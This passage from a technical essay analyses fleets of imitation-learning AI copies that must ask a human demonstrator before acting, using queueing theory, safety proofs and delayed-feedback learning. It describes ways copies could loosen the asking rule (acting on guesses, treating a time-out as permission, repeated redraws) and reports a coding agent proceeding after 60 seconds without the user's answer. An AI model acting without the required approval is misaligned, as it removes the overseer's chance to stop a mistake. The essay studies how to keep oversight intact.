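Sztrik also gives a method that avoids the factorials and fits in two columns of a spreadsheet. When a copy asks a question, the number of questions ahead of it is, on average, the number of blocked copies in a fleet with one copy fewer. For N copies, the average time from question to answer is therefore R = s × (1 + blocked copies in a fleet of N − 1), and the average number of blocked copies is N × R/(g + R). A single copy waits 2 minutes for an answer and is blocked for 2 minutes in every 62, or 0.032 of the time. With two copies, each waits 2 × 1.032, or 2.06 minutes, and the operator can continue in this way up to any fleet size.

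The same formulas apply to the travel agency in the earlier example, where each copy works for ten hours between questions and an answer takes five minutes. With 100 copies, the expert is busy about 80% of the time and between three and four copies are blocked on average. A copy waits about 22 minutes for its answer, including the five minutes the expert spends answering.

### A ceiling on working copies

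In the table, the number of working copies levels off at 30. The reason is that an answer releases a copy for 60 minutes of work on average, and the demonstrator can give at most one answer every two minutes. However many copies the operator starts, the average number working cannot exceed

g/s = (time between questions) / (service time) = 60/2 = 30

This limit depends only on the averages, not on whether the times are exponential or on the order of answers. In an extreme example from Sztrik's textbook, six machines each run for two hours and then need four hours of repair. The limit is half a machine running on average, and the actual average is about the same, with the other five and a half machines broken.

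Research on drones has a nearly identical formula. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from an existing measure called fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can control. Fan-out is the time a vehicle can go without attention divided by the time the person needs to attend to it, plus one. In the example it is 31, with 30 copies working and one receiving its answer. This is possible only if the copies take turns so that none ever waits behind another. If questions come at random times, a fleet of 31 has between 26 and 27 copies working and more than four blocked.

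If every copy stops until it has its answer, no copy ever acts alone where the rule told it to ask, whatever the size of the fleet. But this strict blocking can leave many copies idle. Doubling the fleet from 30 to 60 adds only four working copies and raises the average time to an answer from nine minutes to an hour. An operator who sees 30 idle copies has an obvious reason to loosen the rule, but could instead stop running about half of the fleet and lose very little work.

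### Running speed, learning and working hours

Software can run faster than a person works, but the demonstrator still needs two minutes to answer each query. If the copies run k times as fast, they ask k times as often in human time, and the maximum average number of working copies falls to g/(k × s). At ten times the speed, each copy asks every six minutes, so at most three copies can be working on average.

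Each of these three copies does the work of ten, so the maximum output of the fleet stays the same. Ten copies at normal speed do as much as 9.6 copies that never stop. If the ten run ten times as fast, they do as much as 30 such copies, because about seven of the ten are blocked at any moment. The tenfold increase in speed only about triples the output, and any further increase adds almost nothing.

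Today's agents already stop at short intervals. Anthropic found that the median turn of its coding agent Claude Code lasts around 45 seconds, according to the AI newsletter Latent Space. A turn can end with finished work or a question. But if every turn lasted 45 seconds and then required two minutes of a person's time, an agent would spend almost three quarters of its time waiting, even if that person handled no other agents.

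Learning raises the ceiling because it lengthens the time between questions. If that time doubles, the ceiling in the example rises from 30 to 60, and the number of blocked copies in a fleet of 60 falls from 30 to about 6.

Blocking also slows learning, since idle copies gain no experience. In the pilot described earlier, 100 copies would have started by asking about 31 questions an hour, while the demonstrator could answer 12. Without waits, their question rate would have fallen to 12 an hour after about 33 hours. With strict blocking, it would have reached that level only after the demonstrator had answered about 560 questions, which would have taken her about 47 hours. During the first 40-hour week, the copies would have done roughly 2,700 copy-hours of work instead of 4,000.

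The demonstrator's working hours matter even more. Suppose she works eight hours a day and leaves 30 copies running when she goes home. About 26 of them are working when she leaves, and each continues for an average of one hour before it has a question. After three hours only one or two are still working, and by morning all 30 are blocked. In the 16 hours she is away, the copies do about 26 copy-hours of work out of a possible 480. In a rough calculation with average flows, the backlog falls to 11 after her first hour back and to its usual four after the second.

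In an eight-hour working day, the demonstrator can give at most 240 answers, enough for 240 copy-hours of work. Spread over 24 hours, that is an average of ten working copies, a third of the previous ceiling. Her absence also affects copies that ask less often. If 1,000 copies each ask once every 60 hours, about 234 of them stop during a 16-hour night, and answering their questions takes nearly all of her working day.

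### How well the model describes people

In *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*, Chu and Rouse tested a finite-source queue on people in a simulated cockpit. Eight engineering students watched six aircraft subsystems, such as the engines and the fuel, and worked through a checklist whenever one needed attention. Each subsystem needed attention about once a minute in the easier runs and about twice a minute in the harder ones.

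With an autopilot flying the aircraft and no computer assistance, the model predicted an average of 9.7 seconds from event to completed action in the easier runs, and the students took 9.7 seconds. In the harder runs it predicted about 15 seconds, and they took 15.8. The predictions were less accurate when the students also had to fly by hand. The model then predicted 20 seconds in the easier runs, where they took 24, and 33 seconds in the harder runs, where they took 28. Chu and Rouse had measured the model's parameters in the experiment and did not adjust them afterwards. The formulas above are less detailed than their model, but with six seconds per event, a value chosen to fit the easier runs, they give 9.8 and 14.5 seconds for the autopilot runs.

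This is good evidence that a finite-source queue can describe one person serving several machines, at least for short, well-defined tasks. An earlier experiment supports another of the model's assumptions. Walden and Rouse (1977) developed the unaided version of the model for that experiment in *A queueing model of pilot decision making*. Chu and Rouse report that when events became more frequent, the average time per task did not appear to change, but participants tended to take more incorrect actions. For imitators, that is a safety problem that a calculation of waiting times cannot reveal, because a wrong answer releases a copy as quickly as a right one.

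### What the formulas leave out

Most of the features missing from the model, such as uneven answering times, make real waits longer. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) study tasks that queue for scarce human attention. They use a standard formula for an open queue, in which the wait before service is proportional to (1 + c²)/2, where c² is the variance of the service time divided by the square of its mean. If nine answers in ten take one minute and the tenth takes 11, the average is still two minutes, but c² is 2.25, compared with 1 for exponential times. The wait before the demonstrator starts on a question is then about 60% longer than with exponential times. If every answer took exactly two minutes, the wait would be half as long as with exponential times. Both effects should be smaller in a fleet that stops to wait, because a longer queue reduces the number of new questions.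 The ceiling doesn't change, since it depends only on the average answering time.

Breaks reduce the maximum number of working copies and lengthen the waits. A demonstrator who is away for ten minutes in every hour can give 25 answers instead of 30, so at most 25 copies can be working. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the person is available in each period with a fixed probability, independently of the period before, but real absences come in blocks, such as a lunch hour or a meeting. An operator who accounts for them only by lengthening the average service time will get the maximum right but underestimate the waits.

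Switching between subjects has a similar effect. If the demonstrator needs an extra minute to read each new client's history, an answer takes three minutes and the ceiling falls to 20. A pilot study with four copies may miss this, because the demonstrator can still remember all their clients. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023) simulate trucks that queue for remote drivers, including takeover times and rest periods. They find that 0.6 drivers per truck are always enough to avoid delays, and that 0.4 can be enough if the operator accepts small delays. But more machines do not always mean slower service. In the air-taxi data that Saephan and Sadler use, the average radio call took 14.6 seconds with four aircraft and 13.6 with twelve, probably because the calls followed a fixed script.

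Cummings and Mitchell estimated the combined effect of such delays from a simulation in which each operator supervised four drones. Including the delays reduced the predicted number of drones that one operator could supervise by up to 67%. The largest cause was operators failing to notice that a drone needed them. In a highly automated version, where the other delays should have been small, this alone reduced the prediction by 36%. A copy that sends an explicit query should lose less time this way, though a demonstrator can still overlook a message.

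The model also treats questions as independent, but copies of the same imitator have the same gaps in their knowledge. If a new kind of situation makes all 20 copies in a fleet ask at once, the last copy gets its answer after 40 minutes and the average wait is 21 minutes, compared with 4.5 minutes in the table. Such bursts don't change the ceiling if the average question rate stays the same, but they can make waits much longer than the formulas predict.

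Finally, the formulas don't account for limits on how hard a person can work. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time, and Saephan and Sadler add that performance also declines when they are busy less than 40% of the time. In the example, the demonstrator stays between these limits with 13 to 22 copies. With 22 copies, fewer than two are blocked on average and an answer arrives after about five minutes. Adding eight more would raise the number of working copies from 20 to 26, but she would then be busy 87% of the time, and the copies would learn from answers she gives under that pressure.

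## Deciding what a copy does while it waits

The waiting-time formulas assume that a blocked copy does nothing and that its situation stays the same until the answer arrives. This can be nearly true for a program that edits files, but not for a delivery robot halfway across a road, because the traffic keeps moving. An operator therefore has to decide in advance what a copy does while it waits. The decision affects how much work the fleet loses and whether the safety theorems of Cohen and colleagues still apply.

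### Four options

The simplest rule is for the copy to stop completely. According to *Claude Code Digest* (2026), an unofficial summary of updates to Anthropic's coding agent, an unattended session can pause at a restricted step, such as a change to the structure of a database, and resume with its context intact after a developer approves it. In the earlier example with 30 copies, stopping leaves a copy idle for about nine minutes per question. This suits tasks in which little happens during the wait, as when the robot is on the pavement. If the robot stops in the road, a car may hit it.

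A copy can instead take a default action that its designers believe to be safe, such as returning to the kerb. For a database task, this might be leaving the old version running. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, treat the default as a separate policy that controls the machine whenever no chosen action is available. Common examples are standing still and repeating the last action. In the worst case, where the default is always a poor choice, the loss grows in proportion to the time spent on it. Defaults fail in unusual situations that the designers did not foresee, such as when roadworks have removed the kerb. This matters especially for an imitator because it asks for help mainly in unfamiliar situations.

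A copy can avoid idle time by switching to other work while it waits. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) describes test versions of OpenAI's coding tool in which a question appears on the screen while work continues, and the user answers when convenient. This works if the remaining tasks do not depend on the answer. A delivery robot has only one body, so it can start another delivery if it is waiting on the pavement, but not if it is waiting in the middle of the road.

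Switching also removes a natural limit on the queue. In the earlier example, 40 copies that stop after each question send about 30 questions an hour, which is all the demonstrator can answer. If they switch to other tasks, they send 40 an hour. About 80 questions are then unanswered after an eight-hour day, and unfinished tasks pile up even though the copies look busy. Limiting how many tasks each copy may set aside would stop this growth, because a copy at the limit would have to wait.

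The last option is to act on the best guess and correct it later. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) analyses a system of this kind. A program decides at once whether to keep or remove a post, and that decision stands while the post waits for a human reviewer. The harm from a wrong decision grows until the review. A harmful post seen by 1,000 people an hour reaches about 150 in nine minutes.

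When a copy can undo its work, guessing can take less time on average than waiting for an answer. If a coding copy guesses correctly four times in five and needs 30 minutes to redo its work after a wrong guess, guessing takes an average of six minutes per question, compared with nine for waiting. This calculation works for a draft of a program, which the copy can discard, but not for an email to customers or a collision involving the robot, which cannot be undone. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025) warns that coding systems often proceed with an incomplete understanding of the task and make damaging mistakes.

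A copy that acts on a guess when the rule requires an answer from the demonstrator is loosening the rule, even if someone corrects the guess later. It can save some of the waiting time without loosening the rule by preparing a draft for each likely answer and putting none into effect until the demonstrator has chosen.

### Why delay breaks the safety guarantee

The theorems of Cohen and colleagues compare the imitator's world with one in which the demonstrator chooses every action. Neither world includes a step at which the imitator has asked the demonstrator and is still waiting for an answer. The travel-agency example includes a "null" action, but the expert takes it when no client needs a restaurant.

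The theorem about unlikely events also requires the fairness condition mentioned earlier. Given the actions and observations so far, neither the next observation nor the demonstrator's next choice may depend on who chose those actions.

To see where the proof uses fairness, let p be the probability that the demonstrator takes a certain action and q the query probability. As long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator takes the action on its own with probability at most p. It also asks, and receives that action as the answer, with probability q × p. The total is at most

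(1 + q) × p

In a fair environment, the same action leads to each observation with the same probability in both worlds, so the observations do not change this ratio. Over several steps, the factors multiply, so any particular course of events is at most (1 + q₁) × (1 + q₂) × … times as likely with the imitator as with the demonstrator. Ten steps with a query probability of 0.1 give a factor of about 2.6.

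Now suppose that a client who gets a recommendation at once leaves the agency with probability 0.1%, whatever the recommendation, and that a client who waits 40 minutes leaves with probability 10%. The expert, serving clients directly, would lose 0.1% of them at this step. A copy that asks with probability 0.3 loses

0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 10% = about 3.1%

This is 31 times as many, although the proof allows a factor of only 1.3. Every recommendation may have been exactly what the expert would have chosen, but the extra clients left because the copy asked a question and time passed before the answer came. Adding the time of day to each observation does not restore fairness, because asking a question then makes it more likely that the copy will observe a late hour.

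The limit on queries does not require fairness, and neither does the theorem that the imitator's choices approach the demonstrator's. A single copy that always waits for its answer, with each wait counted as one step, still learns to choose as she would in the situations it reaches. But delays may bring it into situations that she would almost never have faced, and the theory no longer limits how often this happens.

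### Three possible repairs

The guarantee holds unchanged for a single imitator if its task pauses while it waits. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two kinds of loss, one from acting too rarely and one from acting on old observations, and notes that both occur only when the environment does not wait. A simulation or a private copy of a database can wait indefinitely.

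Many apparent pauses are incomplete, because stopping a program does not stop its surroundings. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, calls an action stale if it was valid when the agent chose it but a change on the screen made it invalid before the agent carried it out. In a fleet, other copies can cause such changes. If copy 12 pauses to ask about a file and copy 40 edits it, the human's answer may apply to a version that no longer exists. A deadline also makes a pause incomplete. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) includes versions of the board games Hex and Go in which the board stays still while a player thinks, but the player's clock runs down.

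An old answer stays useful for longer in a more predictable world. Riemer and colleagues derive a worst-case formula in which the loss from delay grows with 1 − p^k, where k is the number of steps of delay and p is the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. In a fully predictable world, p is 1 and delay causes no loss. If p is 0.98 per minute, 1 − p^k is about 17% after nine minutes and 70% after an hour. A copy should therefore compare its present situation with the one it described in its question, and ask again if they differ in a way that matters. It can also ask about the situation it expects to be in when the answer arrives. The planner that Muppidi and colleagues test similarly searches for a good move from the position in which that move will take effect.

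Another repair is to compare the fleet with a demonstrator who is equally slow. Some slowness is natural, and *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites an estimate that motion information takes about 100 milliseconds to travel from the eye to the brain's higher visual areas. But to make the environment fair, a copy's own actions would have to arrive as late as the demonstrator's answers. The operator could delay every action by a fixed 30 minutes, whether the copy or the demonstrator chose it. The copies would then lose their speed, and any answer that took longer than 30 minutes would still break the condition.

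The resulting guarantee would also be weaker, because events that are unlikely with a prompt demonstrator may be common with a slow one. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (Liotet, Maran and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that imitates a prompt expert but sees each situation late. If the world and the expert's behaviour change smoothly, the loss in performance is at most proportional to the delay. The paper also constructs environments in which even the best delayed policy does worse than the best prompt one, by an amount at least proportional to the learner's uncertainty about the current situation. For example, a remote driver whose instructions arrive half an hour late would crash often, so a guarantee that the fleet will crash about as often as she does would not make it safe.

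The third repair makes "wait" an action that the demonstrator can also take. Time then passes in short steps, say one minute each, and a copy without an answer takes the action "wait" at every step. This preserves the guarantee only to the extent that she would have waited too. A copy that has asked must wait, but she would have waited only with some probability. The table shows the factor by which this raises the probability of the full wait. The figures follow from the definitions above and are not from Cohen and colleagues.

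| Chance per minute that she would keep waiting | Nine-minute wait | One-hour wait |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 times | about 560 times |
| 99% | 1.09 times | 1.8 times |
| 99.9% | 1.01 times | 1.06 times |

This repair therefore works well where the demonstrator would almost certainly take the default action herself, whether that is waiting or something else. A sales representative often leaves an email for an hour, but nobody would stand in the middle of a road for nine minutes. The table also suggests that a copy should ask before it gets somewhere waiting is dangerous. The robot should settle its doubts about crossing before it leaves the pavement, so it has to foresee them.

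### Answers before and after acting

An answer can prevent a mistake only if it arrives before the copy acts. A later answer can still teach the copies what to do next time, and it may cut short an ongoing harm, as when a reviewer removes a post. If the mistake is irreversible, a later answer can only teach.

In Plaut and colleagues' models of catastrophe, the learner sees the mentor's answer before it acts, whereas in the standard model of online prediction it sees the correct action only after choosing its own. They illustrate the danger with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the learner has no information about which is which.

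Suppose a copy must act in this problem before the answer comes, and it picks action 1 with probability r. It then makes the irreversible mistake with probability r if action 1 is the bad one, and with probability 1 − r if action 2 is. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so no guessing rule can keep the risk low in both cases. If a reliable answer comes before the copy acts, the risk is zero.

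The delay does more damage when there are many copies. If 20 copies meet the problem before the first answer arrives and each guesses by tossing a coin, about ten make the mistake. If they share a posterior and all guess the same way, either none or all 20 make it. The late answer protects only the copies that have not acted yet. A third action that is certainly safe, such as doing nothing in the theory of Liaw and Plaut, would help.

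A copy does not have to wait for the answer to every query. When the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues queries at random in a familiar situation, it takes its own action whatever the answer is. A fleet using this algorithm could let copies continue after such queries, though late answers would delay the learning on which the proofs depend. The rule of Cohen and colleagues does not allow this, because the demonstrator chooses the action after every query.

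### Copies that wait for other copies

In the example with 30 copies, the average of four blocked copies includes only those that have asked a question. If each of the four also holds up two others that need its output, as many as 12 copies may be idle. Waits also add up when copies work in sequence, so a report that passes through five copies, each asking one question, spends about 46 minutes waiting for answers. If the five work in parallel and a sixth combines their results, the sixth has to wait for the slowest answer, which takes about 21 minutes on average if the waits are independent and roughly exponential.

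Copies can also block each other permanently. Suppose copy A locks a customer's account and asks the demonstrator whether to give a refund. She wants to see a summary of the account before she decides, but copy B cannot write it until A releases the lock. Hiring more demonstrators would not help. A copy should release whatever it has locked before it starts to wait, and its query should list the other copies that depend on it.

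Chains also create a safety problem if copies act on guesses. Copy A may be unsure whether a discount applies, guess that it does and pass the price to copy B, which sends the invoice. B has no doubts, so it doesn't ask anything, and the guess has an irreversible effect before anyone has answered A's question. To prevent this, A would have to mark the price as provisional, and B would have to wait when it sees the mark.

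### When silence counts as permission

*A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) classifies agents by whether they act immediately, after a fixed time, after a calculated delay, or only after another party acknowledges the action. A time-out combines two of these, because the agent waits for an acknowledgement but only for a limited time. If the agent then takes the action it asked about, it is treating the lack of a reply as permission.

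Users of Claude Code encountered such a time-out in July 2026. *I investigated the automatic continuation setting* (Tsukuboshi, 2026) describes a setting that lets the agent continue if a question stays unanswered for a chosen period. Days later, the blog post *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) reported that the agent had begun to pick an answer after 60 seconds, even though the user had not turned anything on. Three times in one day, the agent went ahead while the writer was still thinking about the options.

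Thariq, the member of the Claude Code team who made the change, explained on the forum Hacker News that questions had been blocking long jobs unexpectedly. One user replied that he had left the agent alone for hours and returned to find it had stopped early on to ask a question. Thariq apologized and agreed that the time-out should have been off by default, as it now is. He wrote that he had not designed the question tool as a safety gate, but that some users had come to rely on it as one. Another user called the tool a last defence against prompt injection, an attack in which text from a file or website gives the agent malicious instructions.

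Silence is a poor reason for an imitator to proceed if it asked because it was unsure. It learns only from the demonstrator's answers, so after a minute of silence it is exactly as unsure as when it asked. In a busy fleet, silence is mostly due to the length of the queue. Even with nothing else to do, the demonstrator would miss a 60-second limit about 61% of the time if her answer times averaged two minutes and followed the exponential distribution assumed earlier.

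A longer time-out does not solve the problem, because its effect depends on the size of the fleet. In the earlier example with strict blocking, about 3% of answers take longer than ten minutes with ten copies, and about 37% do with 30. A ten-minute time-out would change these shares somewhat, since copies would return to work sooner and expired questions might leave the queue. But a time-out that rarely takes effect in a pilot could still let a larger fleet act without an answer on many of its questions, even with the same alpha and query threshold.

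A time-out is safer if it leaves the question open and either triggers a default action that the demonstrator would almost certainly approve or alerts another person. The software also has to accept a late answer. *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a bug report about the code editor Cursor, describes a time-out that expired while the user was still typing and deleted his text. The question stayed on the screen, but any answer he submitted had no effect on the model.

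## Grouping questions and learning from late answers

A time-out shortens a copy's wait by letting it continue without an answer. Sending the demonstrator fewer questions is a safer way to shorten waits, and it is possible because many questions in a busy fleet are nearly the same. Suppose a popular restaurant closes without notice when twenty copies are about to recommend it. All twenty ask the demonstrator what to do before any of them has received an answer.

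Let m be the number of answers that settle a situation, so that no copy needs to ask about it again. If N copies share a posterior and each asks only after the previous answer has arrived, the demonstrator gives m answers. If they all ask at once, up to N − 1 other questions may still be waiting when she gives the mth answer, and if she answers those too, she gives up to m + N − 1 answers. With m = 3 and N = 20, that is up to 22 answers instead of three, or 44 minutes instead of six at two minutes per answer.

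Longer waits produce more duplicate questions. In the earlier example with 30 copies, an answer takes about nine minutes. If the fleet meets the same new situation 20 times an hour, about three more copies ask about it before the first answer arrives. With 60 copies, the wait is an hour and about 20 more copies ask. Their questions lengthen the queue, so the next new situation causes even more duplicates.

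### Asking once

The following procedure derives from the query rule of Cohen and colleagues, and no published study appears to have tested it on a fleet. When a copy wants to ask a question, the software checks it against those already open. For each answer the demonstrator might give to an open question, the software uses the imitator's models to calculate what the query probability of the new question would become. If every likely answer would bring it close to zero, the software holds the new question back. Comparing the wording would be less reliable, since a question about a vegetarian client and one about a client with a nut allergy may differ by a single word yet need different answers.

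When the answer arrives, the software updates the shared posterior. Each copy whose question was on hold then checks whether it still needs to ask. If the two questions only looked alike, the copy will still be unsure, and the software sends its question to the demonstrator. The mistaken grouping delays that copy's answer, but no copy acts on an answer meant for another.

Late answers are also a problem in active learning, in which a program chooses which examples a person should label. *Stream-based active learning for sliding windows under the influence of verification latency* (Pham, Kottke and colleagues) shows that existing methods get worse or even fail when labels arrive late. These methods judge the value of a label from the data available now, although some of that data will be out of date when the label arrives. The paper's remedy, as described in the survey *Active learning for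 data streams* (2023), is to discard observations that will soon be outdated and to simulate the missing labels before requesting more. An imitator can likewise use simulated answers to decide which questions to send, but it must not add them to its posterior, because they are its own guesses about the demonstrator.

The software must also count a shared answer only once. In the earlier two-model example, Model 1 gives action B a probability of 0.1 and Model 2 gives it 0.4. Suppose Model 1 is true, the demonstrator picks B once, and the software records this answer separately for each of the 20 copies that asked. The posterior then changes as if she had picked B 20 times. With alpha at 0.1, two recorded answers of B are enough to drop Model 1, so one unusual choice would remove the true model for the whole fleet.

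Checking again whether to ask has a less obvious trap. In the same example, a copy takes A with probability 0.6, takes B with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. Suppose Model 2 is true and a copy is waiting for its answer. The demonstrator answers B to two other copies, and Model 1 drops out. The waiting copy no longer needs an answer, but if it simply draws a new action from Model 2, it takes A with probability 0.6 on this second draw. Over both draws, its chance of taking A is

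0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78

although the demonstrator picks A only 60% of the time. The copy has had two chances to take A.

To correct this, the copy has to allow for its first draw. It should leave the queue and take a given action with probability

(new lowest value − old lowest value) / old query probability

counting any negative difference as zero, and otherwise keep waiting. Here the lowest value for A stays at 0.6 and that for B rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The copy therefore takes B with probability 0.3/0.3, which is certainty. Over both draws it takes A 60% of the time and B 40%, as the demonstrator would. A fleet whose waiting copies made a completely new draw after every answer, including answers about unrelated matters, would be loosening the rule. Even with unchanged beliefs, a copy's chance of taking A would climb towards 0.6/0.7, or 86%, and most of its questions would disappear before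 the demonstrator saw them.

### Why copies should not all repeat one answer

It would be simpler to send the demonstrator's answer to every copy that asked and have them all act on it. This is harmless if she would make the same choice every time, but not if her choices vary. Suppose she picks restaurant A half the time and restaurant B half the time, and 100 copies ask her about similar clients. If the software sends one answer to all of them, the probability that all 100 pick A is 1/2. If she chose separately for each client, that probability would be 2^-100, or about one in 10^30.

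Each copy on its own still imitates her perfectly, since it picks A half the time, but the fleet as a whole does not. If the copies chose separately, the number of clients going to A would nearly always be between 40 and 60. With one shared answer, either all 100 go to A or none do, and a restaurant with 40 tables has to turn most of them away. The demonstrator may have varied her choices to avoid this.

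Cohen and colleagues' theorem about unlikely events applies to any event in the whole record of actions and observations. If the fleet counts as one imitator, "all 100 pick A" is such an event. The proof relies on each action coming from either the imitator's cautious draw or the demonstrator's answer for that step. When the software forwards one answer to 99 other copies, their actions come from neither source.

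The remedy is for the other copies to treat the answer as evidence rather than as an instruction. The copy that asked takes the action the demonstrator chose. The software updates the shared posterior, and the other copies then draw their own actions or keep waiting, as described above. Once the remaining models all assign a probability of one half to her picking A, each copy independently picks A with that probability, so the fleet's choices are as varied as hers.

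Variation also changes which questions are duplicates. If each model predicts that the demonstrator always makes the same choice, one answer is enough to settle the question. But if one model gives a 50% probability that she picks A and another gives 60%, dropping the second model when the first is true takes about 110 answers on average, with equal starting weights and alpha at 0.1. The hundredth question can therefore provide useful evidence even if it looks identical to the first. The software should hold back a question only if the answers to the open questions are likely to settle it.

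A human demonstrator who sees the same question for the seventh time may repeat her earlier answer to be consistent, or deliberately alternate. In either case, her seven answers are not independent samples of what she would have done. An operator can instead ask her how she would divide 100 such clients between the two restaurants, but the copies don't normally ask that question, so the imitator needs a model of how she answers it.

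### Batches

Even when every question is necessary, the demonstrator may work faster if she answers related ones together. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment by Hoque and colleagues (2021), who note that people often find it more convenient to answer several questions in a row than one at a time over a long period. The imitator in that experiment starts asking when its estimated error rises above one threshold and continues until the error falls below a lower one. It asks more questions in total but interrupts the person less often.

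In the earlier example, an answer takes two minutes, plus one minute if the demonstrator has to read a new client's history. If she answers b questions about the same client together, each takes an average of 2 + 1/b minutes. The table covers the case where each copy works for an hour between questions and a question about this client arrives every 12 minutes. The last column shows the average time a question waits for its batch to fill.

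| Questions per batch | Minutes per answer | Most copies that can be working | Minutes waiting for the batch to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 24 | 6 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 27 | 18 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 29 | 54 |

In this example, a copy in a fleet of 20 waits about 11 minutes for an answer without batching. Holding questions until four have accumulated would add 18 minutes, more than the original wait. Batching helps when the queue is already long. With 40 copies and three-minute answers, about 20 questions are waiting at any time, so the demonstrator can pick out several about the same client without making any copy wait for a batch to fill.

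Another drawback of batches is that the software chooses all the questions before seeing any answers. Active-learning researchers often score each possible question by how much its answer should reduce uncertainty about the model. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) found in *BatchBALD* that filling a batch with the highest-scoring questions gathers similar, redundant examples and sometimes does worse than choosing at random.

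Suppose three copies ask whether client 2 insists on a Michelin star, and another asks whether client 3 does. On its own, each question about client 2 would reduce the uncertainty by 0.9 units, and the question about client 3 would reduce it by 0.5. A batch of the two highest-scoring questions would contain two about client 2. If the demonstrator always answers that question the same way, the second answer adds nothing, so the batch would reduce the uncertainty by only 0.9, compared with 1.4 for one question about each client.

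The method of Kirsch and colleagues scores the batch as a whole. It adds one question at a time, choosing the one that contributes most beyond those already in the batch, and is guaranteed to reach at least about 63% of the best possible score. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) notes that the joint probabilities this requires become impractical to calculate for large batches. Adding randomness or rewarding variety takes less computation, but the settings need tuning on each dataset, which is difficult when the program collects its data only once.

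Joint scoring can still choose near-duplicates. According to *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025), BatchBALD does not separate lack of knowledge from natural variation well enough, so it may pick several similar points where outcomes vary naturally. For an imitator, these would be questions on which the demonstrator's choices vary. The query rule of Cohen and colleagues avoids part of this problem because the imitator asks only when its models disagree.

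Variety inside each batch also doesn't prevent repeats from one batch to the next. *SIMILAR* (2021) gives the example of video, where successive frames look almost the same and existing methods tend to choose images like those a person has already labelled. To avoid this, it scores each new batch against all earlier labels. *Diversity-Aware Batch-Mode Active Learning for Efficient Sampling in Data-Driven Constitutive Modeling* (2026), a study of how materials respond to loads, points out that the risk of redundancy grows with batch size. Using a method that encourages variety, it found only limited redundancy in small batches of two and four.

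In ordinary active learning, the program can drop a redundant question and lose nothing, but in a fleet, each question has a copy waiting for the answer. Scoring can decide which questions the demonstrator sees first, but a copy whose question is left out of the batch still has to wait until the posterior allows it to act or the demonstrator answers its question.

### What delay adds to the error

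Theorists usually measure the effect of late answers by regret, the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds to the regret when the situations come from a fixed random process and multiplies it when an adversary may choose them.

For the adversarial case, Joulani and colleagues run several instances of an ordinary learning algorithm. An instance that is waiting for feedback counts as busy, and the next decision goes to a free instance or, if there is none, to a new one. If G is the largest number of answers missing at once, this takes G + 1 instances. Each instance sees only its own share of n decisions and never experiences a delay. If the ordinary algorithm has regret f(n), the total is at most

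(G + 1) × f(n / (G + 1))

For an algorithm with regret √n, the bound is √((G + 1) × n). With 10,000 decisions (n) and up to 24 missing answers (G), it rises from 100 to 500. In the random case, the bound is f(n) plus a term proportional to G, or about 124 if the constant is one.

Duplicate questions follow the same two patterns. When the imitators share a posterior, asking at the same time adds at most N − 1 answers to m, while learning separately multiplies m by N.

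More recent bounds make it clearer which delays matter. Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback*, study learners whose loss is convex, meaning roughly that a mistake twice as large costs at least twice as much. Their algorithm achieves regret of about

√(T + total delay)

over T decisions, leaving out constants and very slowly growing factors. The total delay is the sum, over all decisions, of the number of rounds until the feedback arrives. It also equals the average number of missing answers times T, by the same counting argument as in Little's law. With 10,000 decisions and nine answers missing on average, the bound is about 316 instead of 100.

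If the loss curves upwards, as a squared error does, the regret of the same algorithm is at most about σ × log T, where σ is the largest number of answers missing at once. Qiu and colleagues' bound does not get worse if one answer is missing for a very long time, as long as few others are missing with it. For a fleet, this suggests that 100 open questions do a lot of harm to learning, while one forgotten question does little, though it still leaves one copy blocked.

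*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) splits regret into a learning term that does not depend on delay and a "drift" term caused by delay. When the learner sees only the result of the action it took, *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) likewise finds that delay adds a separate term to regret, no larger than the longest average delay of any action. This holds if the delays don't depend on the losses. In a fleet they probably do, because hard questions take longer to answer and a wrong action on them is likely to do the most harm.

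Theory also offers some support for fixed batches. In *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (2025), the learner can track only a limited number of pending answers at a time. If every answer takes equally long to arrive, dividing the decisions into batches gives the best possible worst-case regret.

These results show that late answers need not prevent learning, but they apply only partly to imitators. Regret is a sum of ordinary losses, so its average can be low even when one mistake is irreversible. Most of the theory also assumes that every decision eventually gets feedback, but an imitator learns only from the questions it asks.

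An imitator with a Bayesian posterior can learn as much from a late answer as from a prompt one, because Bayes' rule gives the same final weights whatever order the answers arrive in. The software has to store the situation as it was when the copy asked, because an answer about an open restaurant would mislead the imitator if the record said that the restaurant had closed. Delay still causes extra questions and idle time before the answer arrives, and mistakes if copies act without waiting.

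### When the learner's own questions cause the delay

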